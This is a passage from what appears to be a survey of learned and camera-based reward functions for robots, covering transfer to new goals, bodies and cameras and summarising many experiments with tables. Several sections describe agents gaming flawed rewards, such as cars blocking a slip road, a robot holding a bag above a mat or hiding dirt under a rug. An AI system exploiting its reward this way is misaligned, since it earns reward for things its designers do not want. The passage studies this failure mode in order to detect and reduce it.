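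### New starting points and new goals

Changing where the task starts and ends is an intermediate test between retraining in the same setting and moving to new physics. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) began with a task in which a point had to reach the centre of a plane. Four demonstrations approached the centre along the arms of an X. Adversarial IRL learned high scores along the X and uniformly low ones elsewhere, so a new agent that started between the arms could not tell from the scores which way to go. Its average squared distance from the goal was 0.53 after 5 million steps but fell to 0.08 after 15 million, because by then it had come across the high scores at the centre. Most of the early failure was therefore a capability gap, and a short retraining test would have made the reward look worse than it was.

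Their own method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by what a policy learns from it:

1. Improve the policy slightly on the current R̂.
2. Compare the policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrations.
3. Calculate how a small change in R̂ would have brought those actions closer to the expert's, and make that change.

A new policy leaves the expert's path while it learns, so R̂ has to give useful guidance there too. In the plane, BC-IRL learned a reward that rose smoothly towards the centre from every side, and new agents trained on it ended at a squared distance of 0.04 from the centre within 5 million steps.

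The researchers repeated the comparison on a simulated seven-joint arm. In the 100 demonstrations, the arm reached for targets inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides. New agents then had to reach targets in larger cubes. The largest had 55-centimetre sides, so about 95% of its volume was outside the original cube.

| Size of target region | New agent, BC-IRL reward | New agent, adversarial IRL reward | Original adversarial IRL policy, no retraining |
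|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 57% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 38% |

At 40 centimetres, both rewards transferred far better than the old policy, which supports the argument that rewards transfer better than behaviour. At 55 centimetres, the adversarial reward had lost that advantage. The physics was identical throughout, so the fall from 96% to 34% came entirely from evaluating R̂ in places the demonstrations had not covered. On a real arm, the same reward would have this weakness in addition to any caused by the hardware.

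### Correcting a reward instead of learning one

Engineers can also keep a handwritten reward and learn only a correction to it. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned term g:

R̂(s, a, s′) = handwritten reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the current R̂ and collects comparisons between its behaviour and a reference policy's, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. Training keeps g close to zero where the handwritten reward already ranks a pair correctly. If the handwritten reward ranks a pair wrongly, training tends to lower the worse behaviour's score rather than raise the better one's.

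In the traffic task, for example, the handwritten reward was the vehicles' average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block a motorway slip road, because cars that could not merge did not slow the others down. Lowering the score for blocking removes that incentive without raising the score for everything the reference drivers happened to do.

These repaired rewards mostly passed the retraining test, apart from the decline in glucose monitoring after much longer training. In pandemic control, longer training improved the results. The method's success fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation for the failures they reported, since every round compares the current policy with quite different behaviour. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, so variety in the comparisons seems to matter more than the quality of the reference. The decline in glucose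 monitoring probably occurred because longer training led to behaviour that no comparison had included, although the paper does not establish the cause.

### When the person is simulated too

Most of the labels in these experiments came from a program that picks the clip with the higher true reward, sometimes with random mistakes. Researchers do this because thousands of human labels are expensive, and because they need to know R to score the result. But a simulated labeller is a model of a person, and like a model of a robot, it can have the wrong parameters or leave out effects that are present in the real thing.

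Researchers can vary the error rate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if people label a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the noise lowers that to 75%. Tien and colleagues also simulated people who forget the early part of a clip and people who skip a pair when both clips are bad. The labeller who skipped pairs produced a reward that was at least as accurate on new comparisons as the reward from a perfect labeller, but the policies trained on it were far worse. Skipping removes the comparisons between two failures, which an untrained agent needs.

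Ibarz and colleagues had both contractors and a program label clips from the same games. Compared with the program's labels, the human labels gave better results in Beamrider, similar results in most games, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Agents then got stuck repeating the movements that had looked promising. A program that labels clips by adding up game points would not make this mistake, even with random noise added.

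Some of the disagreement reflected what the annotator wanted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized dying, which the game's score ignores. If R is what the person wants, a reward model that learned to avoid death was correct, but an evaluation by game score would count this as an error. Scores based on a simulated labeller cannot include such cases, because its labels are correct by definition.

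People's judgements may also depend on whether they watch the behaviour on a screen or in person. A delivery robot that passes 20 centimetres from a pedestrian may look efficient in a simulator clip, but the same viewer might find it alarming on a real pavement. None of these experiments had people judge the same behaviour both on a screen and beside a physical robot, so they give no estimate of how much worse a preference model would perform after that change.

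### Measures that depend on a known answer

With simulated users, researchers can also compare R̂ with R directly, and those in human-robot interaction often report this comparison as their main result. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, argue that both common kinds of measure can mislead. The first kind compares the parameters of the two rewards. For example, if a reward is a weighted sum of features, *alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the user's, so 1 means that they point in the same direction. The second kind uses R to score the behaviour that is best under R̂.

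In the paper's example, a vehicle plans a curved path, with one weight for keeping the path short and one for keeping it smooth. The user weights both equally, at 0.5. Estimate A has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and estimate B has 0.6 and 0.4.

| Estimate | Alignment with the user | Loss on the first trip | Loss on the second trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

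The two estimates have the same alignment, but B's loss on the first trip is more than six times A's. The losses on the first trip don't predict those on the second, where only A has any loss. A small change in the weights can leave the best path unchanged or switch it to a very different one, and the weights at which it switches depend on the trip. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the worst-case loss has no limit even when alignment is just below 1, and that a good result on one task guarantees nothing about another.

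They also measured how often this matters, using randomly drawn users and reward estimates in three robot tasks. On average, alignment correlated with the quality of the behaviour at only 0.41 to 0.45. Quality in one instance of a task correlated with quality in another at 0.44 for navigation and 0.48 for driving, but at 0.80 for an arm that served drinks. The estimates were random rather than learned, so these figures describe the measures and not any algorithm. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest scoring each reward on several test tasks, perhaps chosen to be as hard for it as possible.

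With real users there are no true weights to compare with, so we can only check how well R̂ predicts their choices. The feeding reward of Tien and colleagues reached 97.6% on this measure. This test would be more informative if the comparisons included clips from new agents trained on R̂, because a person who saw the spoon go behind the patient's head would not choose that clip.

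## Do camera-based rewards still recognise success on a real robot?

A simulator can check a food delivery by comparing the bag's coordinates with the door's. A real delivery robot has only its camera images, in which the bag may be in shadow, half hidden behind a plant pot or the same colour as the doormat. Some teams avoid this problem by counting coloured pixels in one part of the image, or by writing code that computes the reward from physical quantities the robot can measure. Others use a learned reward that scores the images directly, which then has to work on images unlike those it learned from.

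A camera-based reward can go wrong in two ways. In a *perceptual error*, it scores an image incorrectly. For example, a successful delivery might score zero because glare hides the bag. In *goal drift*, it consistently rewards something other than success, such as holding the bag above the doormat without letting go.

Training can survive many perceptual errors. Suppose a reward gives 1 point when it detects success and 0 otherwise. Let s be the policy's true success rate, t the share of successes that the reward detects, and f the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. The policy's average reward is

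s × t + (1 − s) × f = f + s × (t − f)

A camera-based reward is given for a fraction t of successful attempts and, by mistake, for a fraction f of failed ones. If t and f are the same for every policy and t is larger than f, a policy that succeeds more often also earns more reward on average. The errors slow training but don't change the ranking of policies.

The reward can rank policies wrongly when f depends on what the robot does. Suppose one policy puts the bag on the mat 60% of the time, and the reward detects 90% of those successes and wrongly accepts 10% of the failures. That policy averages 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 points. Another policy always holds the bag above the mat, and the reward accepts this 80% of the time. It averages 0.8 points but never delivers the bag. Because the robot can choose to produce the image that the reward misreads, optimising the reward can teach it the wrong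 goal.

### Turning real images into simulated ones

Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, try to make the robot's images resemble the ones the reward knows. Their method, XIPER, needs videos of an expert in one setting, such as a simulator, and videos of random movement in both that setting and the new one. It works as follows:

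1. *Prediction.* Train a video model on the expert's videos to predict each frame from up to 16 earlier ones.
2. *Translation.* Train a second network to redraw frames from the new setting in the style of the expert's. No frame has an exact counterpart in the other setting, so the network learns from a critic that compares the two collections of images, with a penalty for changing a frame more than necessary.
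3. *Scoring.* Freeze both networks. While the robot practises, translate its recent frames and compute how probable the latest one is, given those before it.

If T is the translator and o_t the camera frame at step t, the reward is

r_t = ln p(T(o_t) | T(o_{t−16}), …, T(o_{t−1}))

The robot scores well when its latest camera frame is what an expert's video would probably have shown next. A separate bonus encourages exploration. The formula does not check whether the task is complete, so a robot that succeeds in an unusual way could score badly.

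The researchers trained agents on this reward in two sets of simulated tasks and scored the agents by the true reward. In eight tasks, the expert was orange and the learner grey. In three others, the learner had a thicker body, which changed its dynamics as well as its appearance. XIPER did better than the alternatives in most tasks. A version without translation did reasonably well when the colour changed, but its performance collapsed when the body changed.

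Small translation errors mattered more in some tasks than in others. With a mediocre translator, agents still learned the movement tasks that tolerate more error, sometimes as well as with the best translator. But they failed completely at balancing a pole on a cart, where a slight error in the drawn angle changes which move is right. The error is perceptual, since the expert's videos still show the right goal.

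The last test used a real Lynx robot arm that had to reach a target. The video model was trained only on simulated expert videos, and the translator was trained on random movement in the simulator and on the arm. When the real arm moved randomly, the learned reward rose and fell with the true reward. Yang and colleagues show this in a graph without a correlation coefficient, and they didn't train an agent on the arm. The test is therefore evidence that the reward can work on real images, but it doesn't measure goal drift under training. A policy trained to maximise the reward may produce images that random movement never did, as happened with the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' reaching task.

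Translation can also remove details that matter. On the Lynx arm, it erased cables and other hardware that the simulator doesn't contain. This helps when the cables are irrelevant, but if one snags on the target, the translated image may still look like a success.

### Progress towards a known success

Another approach is to compare a robot's attempt with successful ones. *SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a large pretrained video network to turn each attempt into a list of numbers. It then clusters the successful attempts and gives each failed attempt a partial reward, which is higher the closer the attempt is to a cluster's centre. Successful attempts get a reward of 1, but a separate signal has to identify them.

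They tested this progress score on five real-robot tasks: putting an apple on a plate, doing the same with a pear, folding a towel, wiping a whiteboard and picking out a playing card. Each task had 30 successful and 20 failed attempts. In the successful attempts, the score rose at 97.8% of steps, and its average rank correlation with time was 0.989. The mean final scores of successes and failures were about 170 standard deviations apart.

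These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers scored successes and failures differently. They compared growing portions of each successful video with the complete video of the same attempt. Longer portions tend to resemble the whole more closely, and the portion closest to the whole scored 1 by definition, so nearly every success ended at about 1. Failures had no such advantage, because the researchers compared them with clusters of other attempts. The procedure doesn't guarantee such high figures, since a general-purpose image network scored lower when tested the same way on a larger mixed set of videos, with a correlation of 0.957 and rises at 83.7% of steps. But the check can't show that the score would recognise a new success, because the researchers used the success labels from the start.

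Fei and colleagues also used the score to train policies for the five tasks, and reported average gains of 66.8% and 86.7% over imitation for two kinds of policy. These gains suggest that perceptual errors on real images were small enough for the score to be useful. The experiment doesn't test for goal drift, because the policies were trained offline on attempts that the team had already recorded and could not search the real world for behaviour that the score overrated.

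### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models can score an attempt from a written instruction, without a translator or a reference video. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure how well these models score attempts by real robots. Each model is given a video and the task description, and outputs a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (full success).

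Most public robot datasets contain almost only successes, so the researchers had to create failures. They paired successful videos with different instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the task is to clean the pot, and a partial success if the task is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short. Other data came from RoboArena, a project in which people in many laboratories run robot policies and rate the results, so its failures are real. A person checked every example in the final test set of 2,831 videos, which covers 14 types of robot.

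The researchers compared 22 models by their average distance from the correct score. The best was an 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained on 45,072 examples built in the same way. It was off by 0.665 points on average, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.691, while the worst model was off by 1.607. GPT-5 mini had also filtered the artificial examples, which may have helped its rank. The models date from around 2025, so newer ones may do better.

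The averages hide large differences between robots and scenes. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one laboratory's videos and 1.366 on another's. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one Berkeley dataset, at 0.395, but its error on another Berkeley dataset was 1.394. Even the best model overall had an error of 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot. A team can't assume that a reward model with a good average will work on its own robot.

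Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks that the reward models had not seen. The arm started from the same policy each time and practised for 6,000 steps. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| Their 8-billion-parameter model | 50% | 80% |
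| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

This is close to the retraining test with its control, except that the policies did not start from scratch. The person's reward stands in for R, so the losses of 25 and 10 percentage points show roughly how much performance drops when the model replaces the person. The estimate is uncertain because 25 points is only five trials out of 20. The difference between the two models is clearer. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained on robot data, had a benchmark error of 0.906, only a quarter of a point worse than the best model, yet training on its scores barely improved performance on the monkey task.

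Lee and colleagues examined some of the model's mistakes. Two were perceptual errors. The model gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper had missed the handle and the drawer was still closed, but 2 out of 5 when the drawer had opened. When they asked for a description of the failed attempt, the model described fingers closing around the handle and pulling. They suggest that it filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. In a third mistake, the model gave a perfect score for holding the monkey above the towel, which a robot could learn to repeat. This is a warning of goal drift, but one example can't show that the model rewards this behaviour consistently.

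### Why false positives do most harm

A missed success usually slows training, because the robot gets no reward and has to succeed again in a way that the reward recognises. A false positive rewards a failure, which encourages the robot to repeat it. False positives do the most damage early in training, when most attempts fail.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a vision-language model missed successes and accepted failures in a simulated task where an arm picks up a can and puts it in the right place. With the original instruction, the model recognised every success but also accepted 26.1% of the unfinished attempts. If those rates held for a policy that succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts would receive 50 correct rewards and about 248 false ones, so about 83% of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

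By the formula at the start of this section, even this reward should favour better policies, because t = 1 is well above f = 0.261, but training on it produced a poor policy. The false positives were spread unevenly across failures. The model often detected success as soon as the arm picked up the object, so the arm could earn rewards without placing it. In another simulated task, fitting a nut over a peg, the predicted reward rose during training while the true success rate stayed at zero. This is the clearest case of goal drift among these studies, and a change of camera can't have caused it because it happened in a simulator.

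Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction and leaves the model as it is:

1. Take a few successful demonstrations and cut each one off at every step, which gives many unfinished attempts and a few finished ones.
2. Score these clips with the current instruction.
3. Show some of the wrong scores to a second vision-language model, which proposes a new instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it does better, and repeat 100 times.

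"Better" almost always means fewer false positives. The method maximizes

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

An instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00, just below the perfect score of 1.01, so the search can get stuck there. The researchers therefore run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result. On the can task, false positives fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes that the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Policies trained on the new scores still succeeded more often.

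The method also worked on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, the arm's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to that of a policy trained on a handwritten success test. These are averages over three training runs.

The experiment also shows how much the wording of a task can matter, since the images and the scoring model stayed the same. The new instructions added details, such as what the object looks like and which faults to ignore, so the result doesn't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone. Some details were false. One instruction called a blue stick red, apparently because of how the gripper lined up with it in the image, and this error made the scores more accurate. An instruction fitted to such quirks may fail when the camera or the lighting changes. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using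 demonstrations from several viewpoints.

### Rewarding progress when something has gone wrong

Many camera-based rewards learn what success looks like from videos of successful attempts. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that this makes their scores too high. They tested three recent reward models on real robot attempts from RoboArena. The first, ReWind, learns from successful videos to give a score of t/T at step t of a video with T steps, so the correct score halfway through a success is 0.5. It also learns to give a score of zero to artificial failures, which its developers make by altering successful videos. The second prompts GPT-5 to estimate progress, and the third is a vision-language model fine-tuned on progress labels.

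The researchers checked how often each model ranked two attempts in the same order as a human evaluator, which guessing would do half the time. The three models' rankings matched the evaluator's on 72% to 77% of pairs when the robot had to pick something up and put it down, but on only 52% to 62% when it had to use a tool. Each attempt's score was summed over all its frames, which can favour longer videos, so the scoring method may account for some of the disagreement.

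Low agreement alone could be a perceptual problem, but the scores within individual videos point to goal drift. In one video, a two-armed robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl, although the instruction said to avoid the bowl. All three models gave the attempt high rewards. In another, a robot spilled nuts while pouring them onto a plate, and two of the models kept raising their scores as the nuts fell. The models were rewarding movement that looks like progress. In a dataset of successes, such movement always coincides with doing the task well, so a model trained on it can't learn to distinguish them.

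Artificial failures may not fully substitute for real ones. When Lee and colleagues trained a smaller reward model without artificial failures (relabelled and shortened videos), its average error over the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On the real failures from RoboArena, whose robot was already in the training data, the error was 0.797 without the artificial examples and 0.806 with them. The artificial examples helped the model recognise other artificial failures but made almost no difference to its scores for these real ones.

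Tian and colleagues showed the GPT-5-based reward model examples of bad behaviour without retraining it. Written descriptions of typical failures hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved the model's ranking accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. On pouring and tool use, accuracy improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for every moment of the failed attempt. The model seems to need examples of when the score should fall, as well as of what a failure looks like.

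### Glare, hidden objects and doubtful matches

Noise from real cameras can briefly turn a good score into a bad one. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reduce its influence by averaging scores in *Large Reward Models*. They trained a vision-language model on robot, human and simulated videos to estimate progress from single frames. To score a real attempt, they take up to ten frames, half of them from near the end, and average the three highest scores. One falsely high score then counts for only a third of the result, and an arm that blocks the camera at the last moment doesn't erase earlier progress. But a robot that drops an object just before the end may also keep much of its score.

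The team recorded 60 attempts per task on two kinds of robot and used the scores to decide which attempts, or which parts of them, a new policy should imitate. They compared their model with the general-purpose one from which they had made it:

| Task | Original policy | Trained with the general model's scores | Trained with the specialised model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
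| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The general model's scores made the policy worse at two tasks and far better at a third, while the specialised model's scores improved it every time. The general model's errors on the first two tasks led it to select bad examples, but the success rates don't show whether those errors were random or favoured a particular kind of failure.

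In simulation, Wu and colleagues could also compare their reward with one that reads the simulator's internal state. The starting policy succeeded in 55.6% of trials, compared with 58.9% after training on the camera-based reward and 60.7% after training on the internal state. Both gains are small compared with the variation between evaluations, and the team trained only one policy for each reward. Training with the model from *RoboReward* gave 53.4%, which is below the starting rate, although that model had come first on its own benchmark.

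Another way to deal with noise is to withhold the reward when the image is hard to interpret. *RARM* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) compares short clips of the robot's current attempt with every part of one successful video. If the best match is near the middle of that video, the robot is about halfway through the task. The robot earns a point only if this position is further along than any it has already reached and the match is good enough. The threshold for a good enough match depends on how well that part of the successful video matches the rest of the same video, so setting it requires no examples of failure.

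The researchers illustrated the effect with one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. With the confidence test, the failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one. Without it, the failed attempt received 1.89 times as much. Four other progress rewards gave the failed attempt between 82% and 97% of what they gave the successful one. This pair of videos shows how uncertain matches can produce goal drift, but it can't establish how common the problem is.

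They also trained a real two-armed robot on four tasks. These are the successes out of 30 after 90 practice attempts:

| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | RoboMeter, a vision-language progress reward | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

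When the robot had to pass an object between its arms, the vision-language reward led to fewer successes than a plain signal at the end of each attempt. Frequent but unreliable feedback can therefore be worse than little feedback. A person recorded whether each attempt had succeeded, so the experiment shows that RARM can guide practice but does not show that it can replace a person in judging success.

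To test for visual noise, Yang and colleagues edited a video of a successful attempt to fold clothes. They added glare, tinted it green, covered part of the image with a black box and distorted the viewpoint. The progress estimate stayed close to the correct value each time. This is good evidence that such changes don't hide a success. However, the researchers didn't run the same test on a failed attempt, so we don't know whether glare could make a failure look like a success, which would be the more harmful mistake.

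Some failures may not be visible. Yang and colleagues note that colour images reveal little about contact forces or how stable a grasp is, and suggest adding depth or touch sensors. Tian and colleagues accept that missing sensors are a problem, but point out that people recognised the failures in their study without feeling any forces, so the video contained the information and the reward model didn't use it. That argument doesn't apply to faults that no camera can show, such as the part in *Physical AI* that reaches the correct depth but wouldn't hold. A person watching the video would miss the fault too, and training the reward model on more videos labelled by that person would teach it the same mistake.

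## Does a reward survive a new body or new actions?

Engineers often move a learned reward to a robot with a different body, such as one with stronger motors, a new gripper or a shorter arm. New physics changes the results of the robot's existing actions, but a new body can also change which actions are available.

A reward that takes the action as an input has no training data for a new action. A neural network will still output a value, but that value is an extrapolation. A reward that depends only on the state avoids this problem, but a new action can still lead to states that were impossible in the simulator.

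Losing an action can make the rewarded route impossible. Suppose everyone who demonstrated a delivery lifted the latch of a garden gate, and R̂ learned to give points for lifting the latch as well as for delivering dinner to the front door. A robot without an arm cannot earn the latch points, even if it reaches the same door by a back lane. If there is no back lane, what the robot does depends on how R̂ ranks the remaining options, as it did when the gate was locked.

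Many rewards also subtract a cost for large motor commands, to save energy or keep the motion gentle. Suppose a robot earns its speed v minus half the square of its command u:

R̂ = v − 0.5u², where v = ku

Here k is the speed, in metres per second, that one unit of command produces. The best command is u = k, which gives a speed of k². With k = 1, the robot drives at 1 metre per second. If engineers fit motors twice as strong, k becomes 2 and the best speed becomes 4 metres per second, which is too fast to be gentle on a pavement. A penalty on measured acceleration would transfer better, because acceleration means the same thing whatever the motor.

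Some failures after a change of body have nothing to do with the reward, because the robot has lost a skill but kept its goal. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a different gripper may let an object slip, or press on it too weakly, even when the desired motion of the object is the same.

### A cleaning robot gets a gripper

Suppose a cleaning robot finds five patches of dirt on a floor. The designers want the dirt gone, so R gives 1 point for each patch removed and subtracts 0.1 points per minute. The robot's camera can only detect visible dirt, so R̂ gives 1 point for each patch that is no longer visible and also subtracts 0.1 points per minute. Vacuuming takes two minutes per patch. The designers then add a gripper, which can pull a rug over all five patches in one minute.

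| What the robot does | Possible without the gripper? | R | R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Vacuums all five patches | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| Pulls the rug over them | No | −0.1 | 4.9 |

Without the gripper, the two rewards agree on everything the robot can do, and vacuuming is best under both. Adding the gripper doesn't change either reward or the results of any old action. But the best policy for R̂ is now to hide the dirt, so the goal gap rises from 0 to 4 − (−0.1) = 4.1 points.

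Adding actions leaves all the old policies available, so the highest possible score under R̂ cannot fall. But the policy that reaches this maximum can score lower under R than the policy that maximized R̂ before. The robot's old policy is still safe because it never uses the gripper. The problem appears when engineers train a new policy on R̂ or when a planner searches through the new actions. Retraining on the old body as a test would not have revealed this problem.

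More precise control can have a similar effect. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents on a flawed reward to control the acceleration of cars in a traffic simulator, rounding each command to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. With finer steps, the agents scored about the same on the flawed reward but worse on the true one.

However, a flawed reward does not always lead to worse behaviour. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards across four environments, mostly by giving agents larger networks, and the true reward fell in five cases. It did not fall in an Atari game where they rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. More capable agents flew better and passed more checkpoints, which raised the game score.

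### Rewards that capture what to do

New actions are less of a problem when they lead to the same outcomes as the old ones. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) tested this on small grids in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* They learned an *intrinsic reward*, an extra reward meant to help an agent learn. In one environment, the agent could collect objects A, B and C. Each object's true value stayed fixed during an agent's "lifetime" of many episodes but changed between lifetimes. A could be good or bad, B was never good and C was never bad. A sensible agent would avoid B, try A and C, and then keep collecting the better one.

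The method learns the reward over many lifetimes:

1. Start an agent with a random policy and draw new values for the objects.
2. Train the agent on the current learned reward, which a network computes from the agent's whole history.
3. Calculate how a small change in the learned reward would have affected the true reward that the agent collects over its lifetime, and make the change that increases it.

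The researchers then froze the reward and trained new agents with different controls. They swapped left with right and up with down for some agents, and added four diagonal moves for others. The reward still helped both kinds of agent learn. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it scores changes of state rather than actions. The reward also worked for agents that used a different learning algorithm.

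For comparison, Zheng and colleagues transferred policies from two methods that prepare an agent to adapt quickly. With the original controls, both policies did well from the start, and one outperformed agents trained on the learned reward, which had to begin from random behaviour. With the swapped controls, both policies did poorly. Neither policy could work with the diagonal moves, because a policy with four outputs cannot select a fifth action. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a reward captures what an agent should do and a policy captures how to do it. They do not claim that transferring a reward is always better, since a reward affects behaviour only after more learning.

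This is good evidence that a reward can be independent of the controls, but weaker evidence about whether an objective survives transfer. The network's input history includes the true rewards the agent has received, so the network could learn in each lifetime whether A was worth collecting. A cleaning robot whose R̂ received the true reward would soon learn that hiding dirt earns nothing. The diagonal moves also only shortened the route to the same three objects, and none of them let the agent do anything like hiding dirt under the rug.

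### Learning from demonstrators with other bodies

Robots could learn from many more demonstrations if the demonstrator did not need the same body as the robot. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) studied a flat simulated world where an agent pushes three blocks into a marked zone. The four agents were three sticks of different lengths and a disc with two gripping arms. The longest stick could sweep up all the blocks at once, while the disc often moved them one at a time and took more than twice as long on average.

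XIRL trains a network φ to turn each video frame into a list of numbers, so that frames from the same stage of the task get similar lists. It takes a frame from one video, finds the closest match in another, and then finds the closest match to that back in the first video. If the search ends far from the frame where it started, training adjusts φ. The average list for the final frames of all the videos is the goal g, and the reward is

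R̂(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where κ sets the scale. The robot therefore scores higher as its camera image comes to resemble a finished task, whatever route it took.

The researchers learned the reward from three of the bodies and trained a new policy on the fourth, repeating this for each body. Agents learned better from XIRL than from the other learned rewards tested, and in some cases faster than from the true reward, which was given only at the end. A simulated robot arm also learned to push an object using a reward learned from videos of real people doing so. Yang and colleagues' image-translation reward still worked with a thicker body in simulation. Neither they nor Zakka and colleagues trained a policy on a real robot.

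XIRL relies on every demonstration ending in success. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, repeated the block task with videos in which agents pushed anywhere from none to all of the blocks into the zone. They held out the medium stick and gave XIRL correct examples of the goal to make the comparison fair. Agents trained on its reward still did not bring any block close to the zone. The reward also jumped at the end of failed videos, so the matching procedure had probably treated their endings as equivalent to those of successful ones.

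A preference model did much better. It learned from 5,000 comparisons generated by a program, some of them between videos of different bodies. But agents trained on it tended to push in as many blocks as they could with one shove and then stop, because the model gave little reward for anything after the second block. The usual accuracy check did not reveal this goal drift. On videos of the held-out stick, the preference model ranked 85% of pairs correctly and XIRL trained only on successes ranked 84% correctly, but that version of XIRL produced better agents.

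### Reward models for many robots

Newer reward models learn from many bodies at once. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, says that a model of task progress should keep its meaning when the body changes, and that the obstacles include differences in contacts and feasible actions. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on more than a million attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot. They tested it on 976 new videos of six bodies, three of which were not in the training data. Its ranking of failed, partial and successful attempts had a correlation of 0.64 with the correct order, compared with 0.50 for the best rival.

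They also used its scores to train policies for an SO-101 arm, another body the model had not seen. On two tasks, these policies succeeded 2.4 times as often as those from the best alternative. As with SRPO, the policies learned only from recorded attempts, so the result does not test for goal drift.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, isolated the effect of the body by having people operate different two-armed robots on the same tasks, in simulation and in reality. They measured how often a model scored a success above a failure, which guessing would do half the time. They also measured the correlation, at best 1, between the model's scores and progress in long tasks where similar-looking scenes recur, so the model must keep track of which steps are finished.

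| Model | Success above failure: usual robot | Success above failure: other robot | Long-task progress: usual robot | Long-task progress: other robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora, a specialised reward model | 90.0% | 91.5% | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 90.3% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6% | 89.0% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.1% | 90.8% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Robometer | 81.3% | 85.4% | 0.02 | −0.08 |

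These models recognised success about as well on the other robot, but were worse at following long tasks. Some other models kept or improved their long-task results, though a model can do well on that measure simply by giving higher scores as time passes. The training data may have included both robots, so the comparison does not show how well the models would work on an entirely new design.

In a more direct test of what the scores mean, Liu, Du and colleagues showed each model successful attempts with the correct instruction and with altered ones that named a different object, action, place or constraint. Flora's score rose most with the correct instruction in 70% of attempts on the usual robot and 68% on the other one. Its accuracy therefore barely changed with the new body, but it was already wrong in almost a third of cases on the usual robot. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 47% to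 38%.

The human operators acted out prescribed successes and failures, so the benchmark has no examples of a robot cheating, such as by hiding dirt under a rug. A model could identify success correctly on every robot body in the benchmark and still give the maximum score to a trick that only a new gripper makes possible.

### Changing the reward on purpose

Another approach is to alter the reward so that a policy trained in simulation suits the real body. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, call their version DARS. It generates its own goals. One policy explores the simulator under randomly chosen labels ω, and a classifier q learns to guess the label from the state the robot reaches. A second policy then trains on the reward

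log q(ω | s′) − β × [log T_sim(s′ | s, a) − log T_real(s′ | s, a)]

The first term rewards the robot for reaching states that identify the chosen label. The second penalizes steps that are more likely in the simulator than in reality. If a step has a probability of 0.9 in the simulator and 0.3 on the real robot, the bracket is ln 3, or about 1.1, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Nobody knows these probabilities for a real robot, so DARS estimates the difference with two classifiers that learn to tell simulated steps from real ones.

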